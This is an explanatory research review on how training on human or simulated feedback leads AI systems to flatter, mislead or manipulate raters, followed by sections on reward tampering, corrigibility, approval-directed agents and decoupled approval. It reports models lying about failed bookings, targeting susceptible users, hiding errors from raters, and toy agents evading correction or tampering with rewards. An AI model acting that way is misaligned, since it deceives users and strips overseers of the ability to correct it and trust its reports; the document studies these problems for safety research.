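Researchers can measure how a model treats the people who rate it, whatever motives training gave it. Three kinds of influence are easy to confuse. An insurance assistant that summarizes a policy could please the customer by praising their choice, but the customer may still know how good the summary is. It could mislead the customer about its work by leaving out an exclusion and calling the summary complete, so that the customer doesn't know how good the summary is. Or it could change what the customer wants by persuading them that flood cover is a waste of money. The customer may then judge the summary accurately, but by standards the assistant supplied.

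Strong evidence, including from a commercial product, shows that training on feedback produces models that please people. The evidence that it also produces models that mislead raters comes from an experiment with real people but small models, and the evidence that it produces models that change what people want comes from simulations.

### Pleasing the rater

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

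OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same sort of approval that the training had rewarded. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community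 forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This episode involved real users of a deployed product, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and does not say how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in ratings can grow during training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the reward-model training described earlier. Shapira and colleagues treat this training as a reweighting of the answers that the model already gives. An answer with reward r gains weight in proportion to e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. Let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest. Training then changes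 the frequency of that behaviour by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers and Z is the average of e^(βr). The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in a fraction p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Write m₁ for the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing answers and m₀ for the average among the corrections. The change in agreement is then

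p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

so agreement increases if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. If the model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training usually changes little. Under gentle training, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

Under harder training, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. For example, a model might agree with users 30 per cent of the time and correct them otherwise. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers earn 0, but the tenth is unusually charming and earns 5, so the average reward for agreeing is only 0.5. At β = 0.1, training lowers agreement slightly, to 29 per cent. Harder training, at β = 1, raises it to 71 per cent, although developers who checked only the average rewards would have expected it to fall.

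Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward back to the raters. If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, the difference depends on the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. Strong preferences therefore count for more than mild ones. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine comparisons and 5 per cent of the time in a tenth, the average is negative, and gentle training makes the model agree less.

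One study measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. In a second test, a model wrote several answers to each question, and the one with the highest score was kept. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is good support for the mechanism, although the theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

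Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents any increase is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example with β = 1 it is about 1.76. They have not tested this remedy in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under hard training might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

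People may not like agreement as much as this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one, using three large collections of human judgements. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points among users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user was right.

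These averages hide large differences. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The results are therefore evidence against a general preference for flattery, but they are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, which requires only that the reward favour agreement on some prompts where the user is wrong. They also suggest that developers could reduce the problem by choosing their raters and examples more carefully.

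Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges that were told to stress values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

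### Long conversations with current models

Short tests can miss much of the problem. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a model for up to 25 turns and adapted each challenge to the model's last reply. One set of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed something false, and another with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. They counted a collapse only when the model asserted the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice.

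| Model | False claim: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2 to 8 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to give the correct fact in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have biased its own results. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

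Models that gave in often still had the right answer. In the cases Tang and colleagues could examine in which a model accepted a false claim, the correct fact appeared in the written reasoning 83 per cent of the time for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 50 per cent for Claude. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. It had also planned to add a correction but left it out. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 22 per cent for plain disagreement.

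These results show that sycophancy persists in recent models, but not that human feedback caused it. Comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback would help. Tang and colleagues included Olmo 3, an open model family that should have made this comparison possible. But the version without the later training often just repeated itself, so its low collapse rate on stereotypes reflected a failure to engage with the user.

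### Misleading the rater about the work

A sycophantic model tells people what they already believe. A model can also raise its ratings by making bad work look good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces this second behavior. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

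The rewards approximated human judgement in different ways. One reward model for the questions was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because their raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The rule's results correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' judgements correlated with one another (0.63).

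| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the raters had not become careless.

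The outputs suggest how this happened. The question-answering model invented more convincing statistics and argued consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the raters wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set but usually failed the raters' first test.

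Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to have been the cause. This is the best evidence that training on a stand-in for human approval can make people worse at overseeing a model, even if nobody intends to make it deceptive, though it does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone.

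The experiment dates from 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might mislead people less often because it gets more answers right, or it might mislead them more skilfully when it is wrong. Later studies of sycophancy do not settle this, because they measure whether models agree with users' opinions, not whether raters can spot errors. The GPT-4o episode does show that favourable reactions from users can hide a decline in a commercial product.

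### Finding the people who can be manipulated

A model that can tell raters apart may treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

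The training produced all three kinds of influence. In therapy-like conversations, the model pleased users by encouraging the harmful habits they wanted to keep. When a booking tool failed, the model misled users by claiming the booking had gone through, because users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead. The simulated users then enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last setup is unrealistic.

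In the therapy setting, the researchers next made only 2 per cent of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would be hard to notice in practice. Even if the model behaved badly with every one of those users, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

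Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

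Because the users were simulated, the study shows the effect of training on exploitable ratings but not how common such ratings are. Developers who use paid raters also have some protection, since the model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it. Developers lack that protection when they use ratings from ordinary users, and within six months OpenAI had added such ratings to GPT-4o's training. In its account, OpenAI describes a general shift towards agreeableness but does not say whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

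### Changing what people want

Simulations of recommender systems, which choose what to show users and are rewarded for clicks, provide the clearest demonstrations that a system can learn to change people's tastes. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

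The system learned to exploit this. It used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer the user's politics. It then showed mostly opposing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan, and in the second half showed articles from the user's own side. Showing the left-wing user eight opposing articles would lose about 2.4 expected clicks. If those articles raised the user's click rate to the limit, the next 15 left-wing articles would bring in about 5.3 more clicks than they would have before. The system recommended centrist articles to centrist users, whom it could not polarise.

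Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had recommendations not affected users' later tastes. This definition separates influence that looks deliberate from the influence that any recommendation has. A much simpler strategy that wasn't designed to polarise anyone earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs consistently produced a polarising strategy instead.

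In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect with simulated users whose tastes could move towards content that made their choices more predictable. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one trained only on immediate engagement. Judged by users' original tastes, however, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the other 1.99. The system trained on immediate engagement also shifted tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues then added rewards for content that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The long-term system's engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21.

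In both simulations, the researchers designed users whose tastes would shift in a way that benefited the system. The results show that a learning system can find and exploit this opportunity, but they cannot show how large the opportunity is with real people.

An experiment with 1,500 people gives some reason to think that ordinary sycophancy does not simply push people further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave participants decisions on topics such as investing, charity and public policy, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI before making a final choice. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite initial leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they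 had talked to the AI than if they had not. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the conversations to move these participants further apart.

This is probably because the AI also raised considerations that participants had missed. On tasks with a correct answer, it made their choices more accurate. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but still did not push them measurably further apart than having no conversation. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that models cannot keep gaining approval just by flattering people more. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend in sycophancy across 54 other models.

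This is encouraging about advice on a single decision, but it is weaker evidence about gradual changes in what people want. Participants had one conversation about each choice, and nobody trained the AI on their ratings, so it could not learn which changes in their tastes would earn it more approval. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment in which an AI instructed to be sycophantic left people less willing to repair past conflicts than one instructed to avoid sycophancy. An AI's manner can therefore affect what people intend to do. To show that training on ratings teaches a model to exploit this, researchers would need to follow real users over many rounds of training and compare their wishes with those of similar people whose ratings the developers did not use.

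## Judging plans by the overseer's present preferences

The simulated recommender system that shifted its users' tastes served them better once its designers rewarded it partly for content that suited users' original tastes. Current-preference evaluation extends this idea to any system that plans. The system predicts where each plan would lead, then scores the outcome using current preferences or the current reward function, not those that would hold in that future. Changing someone's preferences therefore doesn't by itself raise a plan's score, because the system still uses the old preferences to score it.

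### A rule for machines that rewrite themselves

The idea comes from work on machines that can alter their own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical machine that may rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It may even replace its utility function, the measure it uses to judge usefulness, but only if the new function is provably better by the old one. Similarly, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that an agent that evaluates the future with its present utility function will not choose to modify that function or the rate at which it discounts later rewards.

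Everitt and Hutter express the rule as a small change to what the agent maximises. At time k, a standard agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

while an agent that follows the rule chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

Both sums run over the remaining time steps t. S_t is the state of the world at time t, Θ_t is the reward function at that time, and R(S_t; Θ_t) is the reward that function gives to that state. The second agent differs only in using today's function, Θ_k, for every future step.

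Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 per step for useful work, but could rewrite its reward function to give 100 per step for standing still. A standard agent expects to get 100, so it makes the change. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, given by Θ_k, keeps working because that function gives no reward for standing still. It might get more reward if Θ_k were different, but it can't change Θ_k, which was set before it acted.

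The rule protects whatever the present function measures, even if that is the wrong thing. Schmidhuber's example of a utility function adds up the reward signals that the machine will receive. He notes that in some environments such a machine does best by repeatedly activating its pleasure centre, and may delete most of its other software to do so faster. Judging this plan by the present function does not prevent it, because the plan scores highly. The rule therefore helps only if the function measures something in the outside world, such as how many diamonds the agent has delivered.

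### Three agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the rule with a small grid in which an agent can push two rocks and one diamond into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. One setting fixes the reward per time step for each rock in the goal area, and another does the same for each diamond. Each setting can be +1 or −1, and both start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent can flip each setting by stepping on a particular square. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both. The direct route to the rocks and diamond crosses the user's square.

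Once each agent has finished moving things, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Agent | Final settings (rocks, diamonds) | In the goal area | Reward received | Reward by the user's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Two rocks, one diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Uses the present function and foresees its own change of goals | +1, −1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses the present function and ignores future changes | −1, +1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

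The agent that receives the least reward is the only one that does what the user wants.

The agent that foresees its own change of goals scores the future with the mistaken settings. If it crosses the user's square, its later self will deliver the diamond and leave the rocks, which is worth −1 per step under those settings. If it goes around, it will deliver the rocks and score 2, so it avoids the user. It also leaves the settings alone, since flipping them would make its later self do different work. This shows a drawback of Hibbard's result, because an agent that has no reason to tamper with its goal also has a reason to stop anyone else from correcting it. By the user's standard, this agent does even worse than the one that tampers.

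The third agent plans as if its later selves will keep the present settings, whatever happens. It expects to score 2 per step by either route, so it takes the shorter one, across the user's square. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent plans with the correct ones from then on. If the correction came later, the agent might push rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them.

This agent accepts correction but does not seek it. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would keep delivering rocks until the user came to it. It also does not protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it seems much more important when the initial reward function is probably wrong.

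An agent that ignores future changes to its utility function also sees no benefit in learning what its user wants. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich without knowing the customer's address. Suppose there are ten equally likely addresses, so the drone's present function assigns a value of 0.1 to a delivery at each. A phone call would reveal the right address, and the drone's later function would assign a value of 1 to a delivery there. But the present function still assigns that delivery 0.1, so the call appears to gain nothing. To recognize the call's value, the drone must score actions with the function it will have afterward. This is safe only if the drone cannot choose what it will learn, which uninfluenceable learning is meant to ensure.

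### Tests in trained agents

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment in a similar grid. The reward function correctly favoured diamonds at the start, but the agent could push a word that switched the reward to rocks, which were more plentiful. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word. An agent that chose actions using its current reward function left the word alone, so it earned less reward but collected more diamonds. It had learned separate forecasts for rocks and diamonds, and acted on whichever forecast matched the current reward function. Because this function was correct from the start, the experiment tested whether the agent would resist tampering but not whether it would accept a correction.

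*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) measured how often agents collecting fruit in another small grid accepted updates to their goals. Standard agents rejected about 95 per cent of the updates. A small bonus for accepting them made almost no difference, while a large bonus raised acceptance to 88 per cent in one version of the grid and 74 per cent in another. In the first version, agents whose goals the researchers had rebuilt to allow updates accepted 98 per cent. Ordinary training can therefore produce resistance to correction, at least in a toy setting, and a bonus does not reliably remove it.

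Developers might also choose between the two designs without realising it. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses of two standard learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent will actually do next, and some versions may produce agents that foresee their own changes of goal. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next do whatever looks best by its present estimates, and may produce agents that ignore such changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds the rule into practical methods related to Q-learning and applies it to some kinds of reward hacking besides tampering. These steps are useful, but none of the three projects puts a human overseer in the place of the reward function.

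### Why a person is a harder case than a reward function

The guarantees in the rocks-and-diamonds analysis depend on three assumptions, one of which is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the function. For example, an agent in a negotiation might rewrite its reward function to convince the other side that it will cooperate.

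The function must also be uninformative, meaning that later versions of it reveal nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent might tamper with its function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores future changes to its function has no such incentive, because it plans as if it will never see the later versions.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that its score for a future may depend on what the world is like then, but not on which reward function is in force. If developers add a point for every step at which the agent's reward function favours diamonds, the agent has a reason to change its function to favour diamonds, even though its present function does the scoring.

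Everitt and Hutter conclude that, under all three assumptions, the agent that foresees changes to its function can have an incentive to preserve that function but not to change it. The agent that ignores those changes has no incentive to influence its function, and this conclusion requires only the private and state-based assumptions.

A human overseer's preferences are neither private nor state-based. They are not private, because people act on them. Suppose an AI system advises a transport minister who wants fewer road deaths but dislikes speed cameras. If the system's goal is to reduce deaths, it has an incentive to make the minister like cameras more, because the minister will then pay for them. Scoring the result by the minister's present wish for fewer deaths does not remove this incentive. The preferences are not state-based, because they include preferences about what to want. A smoker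 may wish to stop craving cigarettes, and a plan to change the smoker's desires succeeds by that present preference. Whether a system should act on such wishes depends on whether present preferences deserve priority.

Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the same gap in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They credit Daniel Dewey (2011) with the design in which an agent evaluates futures with its own utility function. Such an agent has no reason to seize its reward signal, but if its job is to serve people, it might still drug them to make that job easier.

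### Putting the present overseer in the judge's seat

The natural next step is to have the present overseer judge the whole plan, including its effects on them. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski treats approval-direction as this step, with the human replacing the reward function. A brainwashed human would rate the plan to brainwash them highly, but the human judging it now has not been brainwashed and would give it a low rating.

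The protection comes partly from the overseer's dislike of manipulation. The minister would presumably reject a plan to win their support for speed cameras with misleading figures, even if it would save lives. A minister who didn't mind being misled for a good cause would approve the plan, and the system would carry it out.

The overseer must also judge what the plan would actually do. In another of Everitt and Hutter's grids, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. A reward function that scores camera images will give this plan a high score in advance, because the predicted images are full of diamonds. Everitt and Hutter discuss a remedy proposed by Hibbard, which is to score the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. The agent knows that the pictures are not diamonds, so taping them up no longer raises the score. But this works only if the reward function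 interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Similarly, an overseer who judges a plan by the report it will produce can approve a deception. To judge the plan by the system's beliefs instead, the overseer has to understand them.

Byrnes took up Demski's idea in March 2026. He has always doubted the training methods Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents, but thinks the idea may be worth saving. As evidence, he cites people who take pride in being honest and will not deceive a mentor they admire. Byrnes attributes this pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it immediately pleasant to think of oneself as someone the mentor would admire.

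This differs from planning to be praised. Byrnes thinks some people keep to their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. The figure they admire can be dead or fictional. The comparison is useful because it suggests that a generally intelligent mind can work this way in practice, though it does not show how to build one.

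### A stand-in for the overseer

Byrnes sees two difficulties in giving an AI the same arrangement. One is that the overseer may be unable to read the AI's plans and could not keep up with them, so a learned imitation must take the overseer's place. An AI that considered one plan per second for 16 hours a day, which Byrnes thinks is slower than people do, would consider about 21 million plans a year. A reviewer who spent a minute on each plan and worked 2,000 hours a year could check 120,000, so the AI would need about 175 reviewers. If an imitation replaces them, whether the arrangement works depends on what happens when the imitation and the real overseer disagree.

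The other difficulty is that the imitation is limited to what the overseer knows. A person can rate finished work even though the AI may have used ideas that the person could never have followed, but an imitation used during planning has to judge those ideas as they come up.

Christiano's essay on Arbital offers an answer to this. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second, and each gets the rating Hugh would give after thinking about it in depth, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. This is reasonable for work that divides into steps Hugh can judge, but less convincing for choosing between research directions, where one step may require most of what an expert knows.

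In reply to Byrnes, Dai also argued that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good, because an imagined mentor only says what the person expects, while a real one can object. He could not think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the imagined approval of historical or fictional figures. He thought people in these fields mostly want approval from living colleagues. He doubted that the example of good people shows much about AI, because their limited intelligence may be part of what keeps them good. Developers could limit an AI's intelligence in the same way, but he argued that somebody would copy the design and remove the limit.

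Byrnes answered that he cares less about what people mainly do than about what a brain can do, which a few examples are enough to show. He added that pride in one's character grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval. This is a fair reply about whether the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't fully answer Dai, since the person may have learned the wrong lesson from that approval and by then may no longer be listening to criticism.

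An AI's developers could supply the missing correction by updating the imitation with new ratings from the real overseer, but the system might then try to influence those ratings. The agent that ignores future changes suggests a way to avoid this. The system would judge every plan with the current imitation and accept each update when it arrived, but it would not take future updates into account when planning. It would therefore have no reason to influence the ratings to make the next imitation more favorable. It might still change the overseer by accident, and the next imitation would then copy the changed views.

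### Searching for plans that fool the judge

Turner objects to a different part of the design, the search for the highest-rated plan. He argues that this is also a search for mistakes in the rating, even if the agent does not try to alter the judge. Suppose developers use the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the agent cannot influence him. But he would rate some plans far higher than they deserve, and a thorough search will tend to find them.

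Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child therefore gains from any plan that would fool her, and Turner thinks an approval-directed agent resembles him. Turner estimates a chance of about 95 per cent that developers will fail to train a judge that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 per cent even if the judge is somewhat more intelligent.

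He makes a partial exception for agents that choose among a few simple actions, as Arthur might. But the problem returns when an action can be a few paragraphs of English. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰⁰ sequences of 200 words, and no overseer could judge all of them correctly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* cites a similar theoretical result from 2022, in which Skalse and colleagues showed that designers cannot prevent reward hacking without restricting the agent's possible policies or controlling how hard it optimises.

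Turner proposes instead to give the AI good values directly, so that it resembles the first child. It would still compare plans, but only a few, and it would want to avoid errors in its own judgement rather than exploit them. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers could get those values slightly wrong too. A child who learned to value difficult work, which was not quite what his mother meant, might enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. Shah also argued that considering only a few plans gives no protection unless something makes those plans good. He pointed out that a flawed judge can be acceptable as long as the planner cannot find or exploit the flaws.

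Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. Two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds. An agent that wants high ratings for its diamond plans might not make any diamonds. Shah accepted that a well-meaning agent can still act well despite small flaws in its values, but denied that developers know how to make sure the flaws are small. If they accidentally reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures, and it will pursue them as competently as it would have pursued diamonds.

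Shah seems right that neither approach escapes the problem of teaching the AI the right thing, but Turner's objection identifies a special weakness in judging plans by predicted approval. A mistake in an agent's values does harm when the agent acts on it, whereas a thorough search for high ratings selects for the plans that the judge overrates most. The most direct remedy is to search less, for example by having the agent choose among a few plans that a separate system wrote without trying to maximise the rating. This gives up some of the benefit of a powerful planner, and a planner that wrote misleading plans for other reasons could still get them approved.

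### How much of the relocation objection returns

Current-preference evaluation removes one kind of error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that state, so a corrupted state can produce feedback that rates it highly. *Embedded Agency* calls such states "self-aggrandizing". If the present overseer judges plans instead, the approval of an overseer corrupted in some future doesn't affect whether the AI pursues that future. Developers then need a good model only of people as they are now, and they can test it against those people before relying on it.

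The relocation objection applies here too, because the model of the overseer's approval must be right about plans unlike any the overseer has rated. A powerful search makes this harder, since it favours the unusual plans on which the model is most likely to be wrong. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. When a person takes the place of that function, the unsolved problem is how to model the person's approval.

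How accurate the system's model of the overseer must be depends on the plan. A rough model is enough to predict that almost anyone would object to brainwashing. It is harder to judge a plan in which the system writes the overseer an accurate memo that omits the best counterargument. Some overseers would call this good editing and others manipulation, and the same overseer's answer might depend on how the plan is described. To rate the plan correctly, the model must distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation. This is close to defining a valid argument, which Soares thought developers could not do.

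An overseer could avoid making that distinction by giving a low rating to every plan that relies on changing the overseer's mind. This rule would barely limit a system that runs a warehouse, but an adviser could hardly work under it, because the overseer often wants an adviser to change their mind.

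## Decoupled approval: rating an action other than the one taken

An overseer has to judge a plan before the agent carries it out, or the plan may already have changed the overseer's views. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the obvious way to arrange this, in which the agent sends the overseer a description of each action and waits for a score before acting. Even an action that would tamper with the scores gets an accurate score, because it has not happened yet. But an agent that learns from millions of actions can't wait for a person each time. The paper's alternative, decoupled approval, lets the agent act at once while the overseer rates a second action, which the agent picks separately and does not carry out.

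### What happens at each step

To describe such problems, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, defined the corrupt-feedback decision process. It adds two things to the usual states, actions and rewards. At each step the agent can send the overseer a query, which here asks how good some action k would be in the present state s. And a corruption function c can change the overseer's reply before the agent receives it. If the true reply is δ(s, k), and the agent's own action leads to a new state s′, the agent receives

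c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

The corruption depends on s′, the state the agent's action produced. If the action overwrote the file where ratings are stored, the agent reads the overwritten file. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a personal assistant, the true reply reflects what the user would want before any manipulation. The function c therefore covers both a forged rating and a sincere one from a user whose mind the assistant has changed.

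Because approval already reflects long-term consequences, the agent's discount factor is 0. One version of the method uses the same kind of update as Turner's example of the tidy robot:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy π, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, which leads to the next state s′.
4. Receive the rating of k, possibly corrupted: d = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
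5. Update the network's adjustable numbers: θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s).

The last step changes the probability of k, the action that the overseer rated. If the agent always asked about the action it was taking, so that k = a, this would be ordinary training on approval. Decoupled approval adds only one random draw, to choose k separately from a.

### Why a uniform shift cancels

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query:

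c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′).

The amount c(s′) may depend on what the agent has just done, but not on what it asked about. A button that adds ten points to whatever rating comes next would fit this assumption. The average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into two factors because s′ depends on a, and the agent drew a independently of k. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. The last term therefore drops out, leaving the update that uncorrupted ratings would have produced. In ordinary training k and a are the same action, so the term does not split and the corruption remains.

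Customers of the flattering assistant would rate honesty 0.8 and flattery 0.3, but flattery adds 1 to the next rating. Suppose the assistant flatters half the time. A query about an honest answer gets 0.8 if the assistant has just been honest and 1.8 if it has just flattered, for an average of 1.3. A query about flattery gets 0.3 or 1.3, for an average of 0.8. The averages differ by 0.5, the same as the true ratings. Ordinary training compares 0.8 for honesty with 1.3 for flattery, because it collects ratings only for the action just taken.

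If a single number sets the log-odds of flattery, and p is the probability of flattery, the average push on that number is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two average ratings. At p = 0.5, this is +0.125 in ordinary training, which makes flattery more likely, and −0.125 with decoupling, which makes it less likely.

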